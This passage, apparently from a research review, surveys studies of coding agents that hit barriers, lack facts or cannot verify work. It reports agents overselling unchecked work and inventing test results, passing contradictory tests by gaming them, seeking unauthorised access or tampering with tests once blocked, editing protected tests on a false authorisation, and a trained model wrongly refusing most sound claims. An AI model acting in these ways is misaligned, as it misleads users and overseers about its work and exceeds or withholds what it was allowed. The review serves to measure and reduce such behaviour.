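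In a further experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3-Coder-30B tasks from SWE-bench Verified with the same three faults, then ran the official tests on its untested patches. The patches were correct in 48 of 102 runs with unreadable tests, 19 of 50 with a damaged environment and 43 of 101 with a lost sandbox. The model solved 50% of 149 tasks without a fault, though the task sets differ somewhat. The patches were clearly worth saving, but they were wrong more often than right, so a user who took them for tested work would often be misled.

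In that experiment, the researchers also applied a stricter rule requiring a patch, a "no" to the question about tests and a report that named the obstacle. Qwen met it in 39 of 102 runs with unreadable tests, 42 of 50 with a damaged environment and 77 of 102 with a lost sandbox. As in the main study, clear warnings were least common when the tests were unreadable. An AI assistant reviewed 74 of Qwen's claims to have verified its work, drawn from runs with these faults and from tasks whose bug was already gone. It found support for 56 claims, contradicted two and could not settle 16. The reviewed claims were not a random sample, but they suggest that a "yes" often referred to some other check.

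A yes-or-no answer can also hide a caveat that appears elsewhere in the report. In some tasks, the persistent barrier is a missing package that the agent cannot install. With the escalation tool, GPT-5.6 Terra switched its answer from "unverified" to "verified" on nine of these tasks. It had tested parts of the code in isolation or with a substitute for the package, and it disclosed this limitation in the text of eight of the nine reports. A program that read only the yes-or-no field would have missed these disclosures, just as it would have missed the warnings that GPT-6 Astra left out of its verifiers in Yin and colleagues' study.

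### Barriers the agent cannot remove

In one run with a persistent barrier, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in a library whose source files it could not change. By step 13 it had enough evidence that it was blocked, but it made 67 more calls and ran out of steps. Without the escalation tool, agents collected enough evidence in 98.6% of persistent-barrier runs, after an average of about 7.5 steps, yet 33.5% of the runs used up all 80 steps. On average, agents made 39 more calls after they had enough evidence.

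Chen and colleagues call this the evidence-action gap. Their rules show what appeared in the agent's record, but not what the agent concluded from it. The agent may not realize what a refused command means, a failure of monitoring, or it may understand and carry on anyway, a failure of control. Some of the later calls may also have been useful, for example in diagnosing the bug for whoever takes over.

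In 3.8% of the runs, the agent made plainly unwelcome calls, trying to get access it had not been given or interfering with the existing tests. In every one of these runs, at least one such attempt came after the agent had enough evidence that it was blocked. Gemini 3.5 Flash made such attempts in 18% of its runs, while the two Qwen models made none.

### Giving agents a way to hand over the task

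The escalation tool ends the run and files a ticket that describes the obstacle, what the agent tried and what help it needs. Chen and colleagues also told the agents to use it for lasting problems they could not fix themselves. Among pairs of runs in which the agent collected enough evidence both with and without the tool, the share that ran out of steps fell from 34.0% without the tool to 6.7% with it. The share with unwelcome attempts after the agent had enough evidence fell from 3.9% to 0.7%, perhaps partly because shorter runs leave less time for them.

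The effect differed greatly between models. These are the results for all persistent-barrier runs:

| Model | Ran out of steps without the tool | Ran out of steps with the tool | Filed a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
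| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 0% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.6% | 0% | 19.7% |

Agents took just as long to collect the evidence with the tool as without it. This suggests that many of them could recognize a barrier but kept working until they had an approved way to stop. The tool's instructions may also have helped them recognize when to stop. Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool, but it seldom ran out of steps anyway. It usually ended by honestly marking its work as unverified, without asking anyone to remove the barrier.

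The tool also led to some premature handoffs. When the sandbox failed for just two calls, ten of 816 runs ended with the agent asking for help, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra. In all ten, the first error came from the file editor and the agent left an empty patch. In 14 other runs by Terra and Kimi where the first error also came from the file editor, the agent continued and produced a patch, and eight of those patches passed the hidden tests.

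### Reminding the agent of what it has seen

For Qwen3-Coder-30B, which made little use of the tool, Chen and colleagues added a monitor to the harness. The monitor detects combinations of errors, such as a refused edit, a file owned by another account and a failed attempt to change its permissions. It then lists these observations for the agent, suggests considering what work remains possible and offers a partly completed ticket, but leaves the agent to decide what to do.

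The researchers tested the monitor on 102 SWE-bench Verified tasks with five persistent barriers. If the agent asked for help, a script removed the barrier and the agent resumed with its remaining steps. The monitor raised the share of runs with a request for help from 16.3% to 42.5%, and the share of tasks solved from 7.6% to 21.8%. Once the barrier was removed, the agent solved about half the tasks both with the monitor (111 of 217) and without it (39 of 83), so the gain came from asking more often. Most of the gain came from barriers involving files the agent could not read or change. The monitor gives no reminder when the sandbox is lost, because it can't distinguish a lasting outage from a short one, and results for that barrier did not improve.

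On tasks without a fault, the success rate was 50.3% without the monitor and 49.0% with it. The monitor never intervened in those runs, so it probably did not cause the difference, but the sample was too small to meet the researchers' standard for ruling out harm. The monitor also did not clearly make reports more accurate. With the resumed work included, the number of runs with an unsupported claim of verification rose from 22 to 32 out of 510, which could be due to chance.

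An agent that asks for help also has to tell the recipient what state the work is in. GPT-5.6 Terra rated 3,149 tickets from the main study without seeing which model had written them, and judged 74.1% sufficient to act on immediately. Nearly all described the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% reported only part of the agent's progress, which includes what it had changed, what it had verified and what remained to be done. Terra gave its own tickets the highest scores, and nobody has compared its ratings with a person's.

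The form may explain much of this gap. It has fields for the evidence, the attempted fixes and the requested action, but none for progress or test results, whereas the completion tool includes a question about whether the tests passed. An agent that loses its sandbox after an edit and files a ticket therefore gets credit for ending correctly even if the ticket doesn't mention that the patch is untested. Chen and colleagues recommend that such forms include explicit questions about saved changes, unfinished work and verification.

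### Tests that contradict the specification

An agent can also be blocked because the tests are wrong. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) takes tasks from two programming benchmarks and alters their tests to contradict the written specification. The mistaken shipping test, which expects a $5 charge on a $50 order, would be an example. The instructions tell the agent to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so if the tests pass, the agent has broken one of these rules.

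In the version based on SWE-bench, some tasks contain two tests that require different results for the same case. GPT-5 nevertheless got the tests to pass on 54% of these tasks, and OpenAI's o3 did so on 49%. The average pass rate across all the models rose from 33% with one submission to 38% when agents could submit several times and see which tests had failed.

The researchers then let agents end the run by flagging the task for a person. The rate fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3, with only a small loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The rate changed much less for Claude Opus 4.1. The original prompt had already told agents to stop and explain any flawed test, but the harness kept returning failed submissions for another try. As in ImpasseBench, giving agents a way to end the run made a large difference for some models.

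Stricter wording alone cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on short, self-contained problems, but only from 66% to 54% on the larger SWE-bench tasks.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones appear to behave better. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave seven of the tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash and told them at the start that the tests contained a contradiction. In 46 runs with no further information, no agent edited the protected tests. When a message falsely claimed that a person had authorized the change, agents edited the tests in three of 52 runs.

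Whether the agents told anyone about the conflict depended on the model and the prompt. When the prompt only declared the tests off limits, Fable asked for a person in all 13 runs, Gemini in four of eight and Sol in two of 12. When the prompt used wording from *ImpossibleBench* that told agents to stop if they found a flawed test, they did not ask for a person in any of the 13 runs, although they still could. The samples are very small. Zhang also revealed the contradiction in advance, so the experiment tests what agents do about a known conflict, not whether they would notice one.

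### Unverified work reported as confirmed

Records of ordinary work can show how often agents claim more than they have checked. In August 2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the research lab Transluce, examined about 8,600 coding agent sessions. Some came from Transluce's staff and the rest from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of open-source developers' sessions with coding agents.

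One behavior it measured is "overselling", in which an agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the record shows. Overselling takes three forms: reporting something as confirmed that the agent did not or could not check, leaving out errors it has seen, and claiming work it never did. The first is the closest to underdetermined verification, because the claim may turn out to be true.

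In one session, an agent added a link to a website's menu and put the new version online. The page required a login, so the agent could not see it, but its report listed the link under "Verified working". The agent had good reason to expect the link to be there, since it had written the code and the update had gone through. Transluce counts this as a mild, borderline case of overselling.

Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions by collecting the agent's claims and looking for evidence of each in the record. A report that the tests passed counted against the agent if the record contained no test run. A caveat excused the agent only if it named the specific gap, so a general invitation to report problems did not excuse a failure to run the tests.

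| Sessions | Number judged | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-chat* | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Severe cases had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live, or involved blatant behavior, such as inventing test results. The rates combine all three forms, so they don't show how often agents reported unchecked work as confirmed.

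The 34.7% is close to the 37% of reports in which Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim. But the 34.7% counts every session with at least one such claim, even if the claim concerned a side issue or the agent corrected it later. It is also less certain than the figure for severe overselling, because Transluce had a second model challenge only the severe verdicts. The gap between the two sets of sessions is hard to interpret because the users, tasks and models differed. Most of the *SWE-chat* sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have replaced.

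Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, relied on developers' reactions instead. They used a model to search 20,574 sessions, including many from *SWE-chat*, for episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what an agent had done. Of the 16,118 episodes found, 22.6% involved an inaccurate report by the agent about its own work, typically a premature claim of success. This method misses false claims that the developer did not notice or mention, as well as true but unchecked claims, which gave the developer nothing to correct.

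From February 2025 to April 2026, developers objected less often per message, but a growing share of their objections concerned inaccurate reports. Part of that growth may have come from command-line sessions becoming more common in the later months. Inaccurate reports made up 26.7% of episodes with command-line agents, compared with 20.4% with agents built into code editors. When Tang and colleagues analyzed the two kinds of agent separately, the share rose for both, but neither increase was statistically significant.

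## Measuring and training when to ask a person

When a request leaves out a fact, there is usually no error message. The shipping function runs and its tests pass whether or not the shop wants to give free delivery to a customer who pays $45 after using a coupon. The agent has to notice that the fact is missing, realize that neither the code nor any test can supply it, and ask. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) measured how well coding agents do this on 300 tasks that leading models can usually solve when they have all the facts.

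### Gaps that appear during the work

Half of the tasks are changes to code bases, taken from SWE-Bench Pro. The other half come from BIRD, a collection of questions that a model answers by writing a database query. Annotators removed or blurred three to five necessary facts in each task, 1,131 in total. Of these changes, 42% are missing values, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. One question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining quick. Another refers to countries in the Middle East, a region that people define differently. A third asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

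Each gap had to be realistic, fit the task and prevent a correct result until someone resolved it. It also needed one exact answer that the agent could not guess, find in its environment or infer from the answer to another gap. This ruled out values with a common default, such as three retries after a failed connection. The researchers then checked that models almost never passed a task when they could not ask, and that at least one model nearly always passed once it had the missing facts. The second check should also have removed many tasks with broken tests, which OpenAI found to be common in SWE-Bench Pro.

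Most gaps are hard to see in the request itself. An agent that reads "quick pit stops" may reasonably expect the database or its notes to define the term, and must look to find out that they don't. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps with full access, but only 11% when it could read the request and ask questions without being able to inspect the database. The drop was smallest for contradictions, since both conflicting statements are often in the request. An agent that asks all its questions before starting work would therefore miss most of the gaps.

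A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulates the person who answers. It compares each question with a list of the task's gaps and typical ways of asking about them. If the question targets a gap, the agent receives the prepared answer, and otherwise it receives "irrelevant question". One question can resolve only one gap, and a question that is too broad resolves none. In a comparison with human labels, 97% of the questions Llama accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones. If Llama's mistakes are independent, an agent that asks four relevant questions has about a 31% chance of having at least one rejected. The agent can rephrase the question, but the rejected attempt still counts against it.

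### Scoring the questions

The benchmark scores questions by precision and recall:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either one is low. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is

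2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / (0.08 + 0.80) = 0.128 / 0.88 ≈ 14.5%

The ordinary average would be 44%, which would make asking about everything look like a reasonable strategy.

Every HiL-Bench task has gaps, so the score can't show whether an agent knows when it doesn't need to ask. The CONTRA study used both incomplete and complete requests. It counted questions about the complete ones against precision and, in one comparison, reported how often an agent asked any question about a complete request.

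### What early 2026 models asked

Elfeki and colleagues tested four models in the same harness. A model passed a task if at least one of its three attempts was correct:

| Model | Passed with all facts | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
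| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The pass rates fall much further than recall because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If it has a 60% chance of resolving each of four gaps, independently, it resolves all four in 13% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 34% of the time. That is close to Gemini's result on the database tasks. With a 35% chance per gap and the software tasks' average of 3.55 gaps, it resolves them all in at least one of three attempts 7% of the time. An agent that finds a third of the gaps therefore has a pass rate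 almost as low as one that finds none.

The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models seldom detected missing information and asked only one or two questions per database task. In one case, GPT-5.4 wrote a query using a column that, according to the notes, did not exist. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but many were too broad to get an answer. In software tasks, all four models tended to fill gaps with common engineering practice, which may explain why Gemini and Claude had lower recall there.

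Claude more often recognized that it was stuck. Elfeki and colleagues examined a class of database failures in which an agent pursues the wrong goal or invents information. They report that in 45% of these failures, Claude submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong, and they take this as a sign that it detects uncertainty without acting on it. But the 45% is nine of 20 failures, all from runs in which Claude had no way to ask anyone. When it could ask, it did the same in eight of 20 failures, which is better evidence that it fails to act on its uncertainty, though still very little.

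### Newer models and stronger instructions

Later models do much better. On December 5, 2026, the ranking on *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, a page by Scale Labs, which built the benchmark, had Muse Wonder 1.0 first with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3, Grok 4.7 with 76.0 and GPT-6 Astra with 65.3. Scale Labs doesn't state there what the scores measure, and some older models score higher than they did in the paper, so it is safest to compare scores only within the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3 in the same ranking, about half of Fable's score. Progress was uneven, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 32.3, below the older GPT-5.5 at 39.7. Two thirds of the tasks have been public since the spring, so some developers may have trained on them or on similar ones.

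Part of the earlier weakness came from the agents' instructions. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran the tasks in commercial harnesses, some of which discourage questions once the agent has started to write code. They then added detailed guidance on when and how to ask, and a second question tool. In Codex, GPT-5.5's pass rate rose from 7% to 53%. The most effective wording was a warning that the agent would fail the task if it did not ask, which raised the average number of questions per attempt from 0.5 to 4.7. In Claude Code, Opus 4.7 improved only from 3% to 15%. It responded better when the instructions forbade it to infer answers from the code, which made no difference in Codex.

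GPT-5.5 could evidently identify many of the gaps but did not ask about them by default. Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they gave blocked agents an approved way to hand over a task. But telling an agent to ask is always right on HiL-Bench, because every task there has gaps. The same instruction might produce several needless questions when a request is complete.

### Training a model to ask

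Elfeki and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They adjusted a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged. Ask-F1 is a poor reward for this because the model would receive a single number after a long attempt, so they split it into parts:

1. The model works on one of 120 training tasks and asks the simulated person whenever it chooses.
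2. Each question earns 0.3 if it targets a gap. It loses 0.1 if it is irrelevant or repeats a question about a gap already resolved.
3. At the end, the model earns the share of the task's gaps that it asked about.
4. Training makes the behaviour in higher-scoring attempts more likely.

If a task has four gaps and the model asks five questions, three of which target different gaps, the reward is

3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 3/4 = 1.45

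The agent that asked 50 questions in the earlier example would get a reward of 4 × 0.3 − 46 × 0.1 + 4/5 = −2.6, and an agent that asks nothing would get 0. The reward does not depend on whether the final program or query is correct.

These numbers also determine how likely a question must be to find a new gap before the model should ask it. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new one adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 to the reward, and a wasted question subtracts 0.1. If p is the chance of finding a new gap, asking raises the expected reward when 0.55p exceeds 0.1(1 − p), which happens when p is above about 15%. The reward can therefore favour asking even when the model thinks a question will probably be wasted.

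The researchers trained one version on database tasks and another on software tasks, then tested both on 30 new tasks of each kind:

| Test tasks | Ask-F1 before training | Ask-F1 after training on the other kind | Ask-F1 after training on the same kind | Pass rate before | Pass rate after training on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 18% | 30% | 46% | 11% | 24% |
| Software | 4% | 12% | 21% | 1% | 7% |

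Training on one kind of task also improved the model's questions on the other. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to "detect unresolvable uncertainty and act on it" rather than learning rules specific to databases or software. The transfer is evidence against the narrowest explanation, that the model memorized which terms a database tends to leave undefined. The penalty for irrelevant questions also gave the model some incentive to look in the environment before asking.

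Other explanations also fit the results. The original model had barely learned to use the question tool, with an Ask-F1 of 4% on software tasks. Either kind of training could have taught it to ask more often and about one specific fact at a time. Precision also rose, so the model wasn't just asking at random, but narrower wording alone would raise precision with this simulated person. The model may also have learned what annotators' gaps tend to look like. The gains in pass rate were about four database tasks and two software tasks out of 30.

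A fairer test of the claim would also include complete tasks and tasks whose missing fact is in the code. A model that had learned to detect uncertainty it cannot resolve would ask no questions about the first kind and would look up the missing fact for the second. The researchers already have a complete version of every task, so adding the complete tasks would require little new material.

### Asking the user or checking the facts

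*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how an agent chooses between asking the user and looking up the answer. It used tests from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and can read and change their records. If a passenger asks for a "later" flight, only the passenger knows how much later, but the agent can look up the ticket number and the free seats. A coding agent faces the same choice when the shop's rule covers a $50 order but not the coupon.

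The researchers classified 19,022 steps where an agent lacked some information in earlier τ-bench conversations. In 89.1% of them, the information was in the records, the company's policy or the conversation so far. In the other 10.9%, only the customer had it. These are percentages of steps rather than of failed tasks, so the 10.9% could still cause many of the failures.

Their system, ProUR, makes the choice by sampling. Before each step, a model proposes five interpretations of what the customer wants. For each one, it suggests possible next actions and estimates their probabilities. The system then splits the entropy H of the next action, the measure used earlier for the median programs, into two parts:

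H(average over interpretations) = disagreement between interpretations + average H within each interpretation

Suppose a coding agent has two readings of the coupon rule. Under one it is certain to write code that charges $5, and under the other, code that charges nothing. Averaging the two gives an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit, but the entropy within each reading is 0. All the uncertainty is about what the shop wants, so the agent should ask.

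Now suppose the agent doesn't know whether the checkout stores prices in dollars or cents. Under either reading of the coupon rule, it gives the dollars version and the cents version of the next line a 50% chance each. The prediction under each reading has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does the average of the two predictions. The disagreement is therefore 0, and the agent should look at the checkout code.

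If disagreement is above one threshold, ProUR asks the user. Otherwise, it checks the facts if the remaining uncertainty is above a second threshold, and acts if it isn't. The researchers set both thresholds using 240 labelled steps from the shop. On 240 airline steps, the system's choices had an average F1 of 74%, compared with 54% for the same model when simply asked to choose. But if all five interpretations contain the same misreading, the disagreement is zero and the agent doesn't ask the user, as happened with ClarifyGPT's matching programs.

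### A reward for useful answers

Reinforcement learning plays no part in choosing between the user and the records. It trains only the small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, that writes the questions. The reward measures how much an answer helps that model predict a known target:

reward = log P(target | history, question, answer) − log P(target | history)

Both terms are averages over tokens, the short pieces of text that a model predicts one at a time. The target is the customer's true goal for a question to the customer, and the next action in a reference solution for a check of the facts. A question whose answer the model could already predict gets a reward of almost zero, and a misleading answer can make the reward negative. During training, the average reward rose from near 0 to about 0.7, so an answer typically doubled the probability of each token in the target (e^0.7 ≈ 2).

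For each situation, the model writes eight questions. A simulated customer or a checking model with read-only access answers them, and training favours the questions that score above the group's average. This method requires tasks with known goals and correct actions. τ-bench's shop tasks include these, but ordinary software requests seldom do.

The researchers compared the full system with simpler versions on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. Apart from the agent working alone, each simpler version changes one part of the system:

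| Set-up | Average success | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone (Qwen3-8B) | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Untrained question writer | 22.5% | 27.5 |
| Checks the facts only | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| Asks the user only | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| Prompt chooses between them | 25.8% | 23.4 |
| Full system | 28.2% | 21.3 |

An untrained question writer provides roughly half of the gain over the agent alone, and training provides the rest. The full system completed about four more shop tasks and one more airline task than the version that chooses by prompt, so the benefit of the elaborate calculation is uncertain. Training also mattered less when the other parts were stronger. Questions from an untrained DeepSeek-V4-Flash led to 28.8% success. When the same model served as the agent, success rose from 37.1% to 46.9% with questions from an untrained 8B model and to 48.2% with questions from the trained writer.

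### Separating the two by prompt

The alternative that needs the least compute is to have the agent report the two kinds of uncertainty itself. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* prompts the agent to score, at every step, how incomplete the request is and how confident the agent is in its next action. If the first score is at least 0.5, the agent has to ask for clarification. This adds some text to each reply, whereas ProUR makes about 30 model calls per decision.

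The study removed details from half of the tasks in a simulated web shop and a text-based household, then tested five models. F1 measures how well the agent asked about incomplete requests without also asking about complete ones. With a prompt that requires only one confidence number, the average F1 was 0.39 in the household and 0.18 in the shop. The new prompt raised these averages to 0.68 and 0.46.

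These scores are less impressive when compared with those of an agent that asks about every request, which would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Accuracy, which also rewards not asking about complete requests, averaged 68% in the household and 49% in the shop, compared with about 50% for always asking. The prompt therefore helped agents distinguish the two kinds of request in the household but not, on average, in the shop. F1 in the shop ranged from 0.15 for GPT-5.1 to 0.76 for GLM-4.7.

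The study also reports that longer prompts distracted agents from their tasks. The average success rate fell from 28.6% with one confidence number to 27.0% with the new prompt, though this difference could be due to chance. The study argues for training models to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, and cites an experiment in which training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy at clarification from 36.5% to 65.2%.

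### What a question costs

Whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely the agent's guess is to be wrong and how much trouble a wrong guess would cause. Suppose a question takes five minutes of a person's time and repairing a wrong guess takes an hour. Asking saves time on average when the guess has more than about an 8% chance (5/60) of being wrong. If the repair also takes only five minutes, the agent should almost always guess and state its assumption in its report.

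Ask-F1 doesn't account for these differences. It counts a question about a colour the same as one about deleting customers' data, and gives no credit for a stated assumption. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked an average of 4.7 questions, of which three or four were irrelevant by the benchmark's standard. A busy engineer might stop answering. Good questions can also save work. In Li and colleagues' tests, the full system needed fewer steps than the agent alone. Its results stopped improving once the limit on uncertainty estimates reached 16 per conversation. With no limit, conversations took longer and were no more successful.

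### Simulated and real people

These drawbacks are hard to measure with simulated users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The models were too cooperative, gave complete information early and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people objected. Agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real people. On an index of similarity to human users, the best model scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 for one group of people measured against another. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulated users on coding and writing tasks.

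Li and colleagues trained and tested their question writer with simulated customers, and told the ones used in training to reveal details only when asked precise questions. If real customers volunteer less than simulated ones, an agent would have more reason to ask them questions, but their answers might also be less useful.

HiL-Bench's simulated person is stricter than most colleagues but more reliable. A colleague might answer a broad question or mention a second problem while explaining the first. But a colleague might also not know the answer, or might give a wrong one, as half of the participants did in one TiCoder task when they had to supply the expected output. The simulated person's prepared answers are always correct and arrive immediately, so an agent trained with it has no reason to check answers against the code or find other work while it waits.

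The gaps may also differ from those in real requests. *SWE-Clar* (2026) builds its 100 tasks from software jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra compared each client's first request with the later conversation between client and freelancer to identify the requirements that mattered. The benchmark turns these into 512 questions with reference answers. Its gaps are therefore closer to what clients leave out, although a model decided which ones were important.

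## Training models to decline conclusions the evidence does not support

An agent that has nobody to ask, or gets no answer, still has to decide what to report. It can claim its work is correct, or it can decline to make that claim and explain why. Developers can influence this choice through the rewards in training.

### What the reward pays for

Suppose a correct claim earns 1 point, a wrong claim loses L points, and declining earns 0. If the claim has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for making it is

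p − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces the threshold to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a recognition system should reject an input. Ordinary grading gives a mistake the same score as a refusal, so L is 0 and any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score.

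With L = 3, the threshold is 0.75. In the earlier Bayes example, the program had a 0.62 probability of being correct after passing the weak suite and 0.95 after passing the strong one. Claiming success after the weak suite has an expected reward of 0.62 × 4 − 3 = −0.52, so the agent should decline. After the strong suite, the expected reward is 0.95 × 4 − 3 = 0.80, so it should claim success.

Handing the question to a person costs something too. If that cost is c, the agent should claim success whenever p(1 + L) − L is greater than −c, which gives

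p > (L − c) / (1 + L)

With c = 0.6, the threshold falls to 0.60, and the agent should claim success even after the weak suite, because an average loss of 0.52 is better than a certain loss of 0.6.

The rule fails if the agent misjudges its tests. An agent that mistakes the weak suite for the strong one will estimate p at 0.95 and claim success. It expects to earn 0.80 but loses 0.52 on average. A penalty of 30 would raise the threshold to 0.97 and prevent this claim, but it would also prevent the justified claim after the strong suite.

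### Learning to refuse unsupported causal claims

Nobody can look up whether evidence supports a conclusion. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, tried to train a model to judge this for causal claims. The unsound claims have flaws such as confounding or survivorship bias. An example of survivorship bias is claiming that free shipping keeps customers loyal, based on a survey that reached only current customers.

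The experiment compared four 14-billion-parameter models. The first was the original Qwen2.5-14B, and the second was a model trained for general reasoning. The third was Qwen2.5-14B after supervised training on example answers, followed by reinforcement learning with another model as judge and a penalty for refusing sound claims. The fourth went through the same process, but with the claims and answers mismatched.

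Each model received the unsound claims with an instruction either to evaluate whether the claim held or to act on the analysis. The second instruction did not invite criticism.

| Model | Correct refusals when asked to evaluate | Correct refusals when told to act | Sound claims refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75–85% | 25% | 8.9% |
| General reasoning | 60–75% | 10% | 28.5% |
| Trained | 100% | 100% | 1.1% |
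| Trained on scrambled pairs | 7.5% | 5% | 91.1% |

The refusal rates for unsound claims come from 40 items per model, and the ranges show where two raters disagreed. The last column comes from 281 sound claims, or 270 for the reasoning model.

The original model could find most of the flaws when asked to look for them, but it rarely mentioned them when told to act. It already had much of what Nelson and Narens call monitoring, and training mainly changed whether the model used it. The trained model also named the particular flaw in each claim instead of refusing in general terms.

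The model trained on scrambled pairs, which contained many refusals that didn't match the claims, learned to reject nearly everything, including 91.1% of the sound claims. Few of its refusals of unsound claims counted as correct, presumably because they gave the wrong reason. The success of the model trained on the unscrambled pairs therefore depended on learning which claims deserved a refusal.

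The study has serious limits. Its single author did not release the raw outputs, and the raters were two sessions with language models whose versions nobody recorded. They agreed on all 160 responses to the instruction to act, but no human expert checked them. With 40 items, a perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as 91%.

The 1.1% false-refusal rate is less reliable than the 100%. It comes from an automatic judge that had also marked 56.2% of the scrambled model's responses to unsound claims as correct, while the two raters accepted only 5%. The raters rechecked 18 of the trained model's 281 responses to sound claims, including all three that the judge had counted as false refusals. One rater found no false refusals and the other found one. The raters did not recheck the remaining 263 responses, and only five of the 281 sound claims were of a kind held out from training.

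Supervised training alone also produced 40 correct refusals out of 40, so the experiment provides no evidence that reinforcement learning added anything. A variant trained on prompts that stated the judging criterion still scored at least 95% on prompts that omitted it, which suggests the model did not depend on seeing the criterion.

Almost no response from any of the four models included a recalculated figure or any other numerical check. On a separate set of problems with definite answers, the trained model declared the information insufficient 58 percentage points more often but solved no more problems. Because the training taught the model to decline without teaching it to verify, a coding agent trained this way might notice that its tests omit a $50 order if the omission were plain from the text, but it might not write the missing test or run a mutant to find a subtler gap.

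### Missing premises and missing evidence

Refusals are easier to reward when researchers have removed information from a question themselves and know what is missing. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. One unanswerable question asks for x² + y given only the equation cos(arctan x) = x, which determines x² but not y.

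Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards are:

| Question | Response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct answer | 1 |
| | Wrong answer | 0 |
| | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with the right explanation of what is missing | 1 |
| | "I don't know", without the right explanation | 0.3 |
| | Any answer | 0 |

On an answerable question, a wrong answer scores higher than "I don't know". The reward therefore encourages the model to decline only questions it believes nobody could answer from the information given, not those that are merely hard.

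Suppose the model would answer correctly half the time if the question were answerable. If it can say what is missing, declining has a higher expected reward than answering once the model is more than 60% sure that the question is unanswerable. If it can't, the threshold rises to 83%. A vague suspicion therefore gets less reward than a specific diagnosis. The specific diagnosis is also more useful in a report on software, where "I have not tested an order of exactly $50" gives the user far more information than "this may contain errors".

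The model performed substantially better after training. Liang and colleagues report that it handled unanswerable questions about as well as some much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1. But the method needs a reference explanation for each missing premise. For software, a deliberately planted bug that the tests miss could serve the same purpose.

Whether a search agent can answer a question depends on what it finds. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent with the usual reward, given only for an answer that matches the reference. To test it, they deleted the passages that contained the answers to a set of questions. The agent declined 47% of these questions before training. Within 100 training steps, this fell to between 3% and 14%, as the threshold rule predicts when L is 0.

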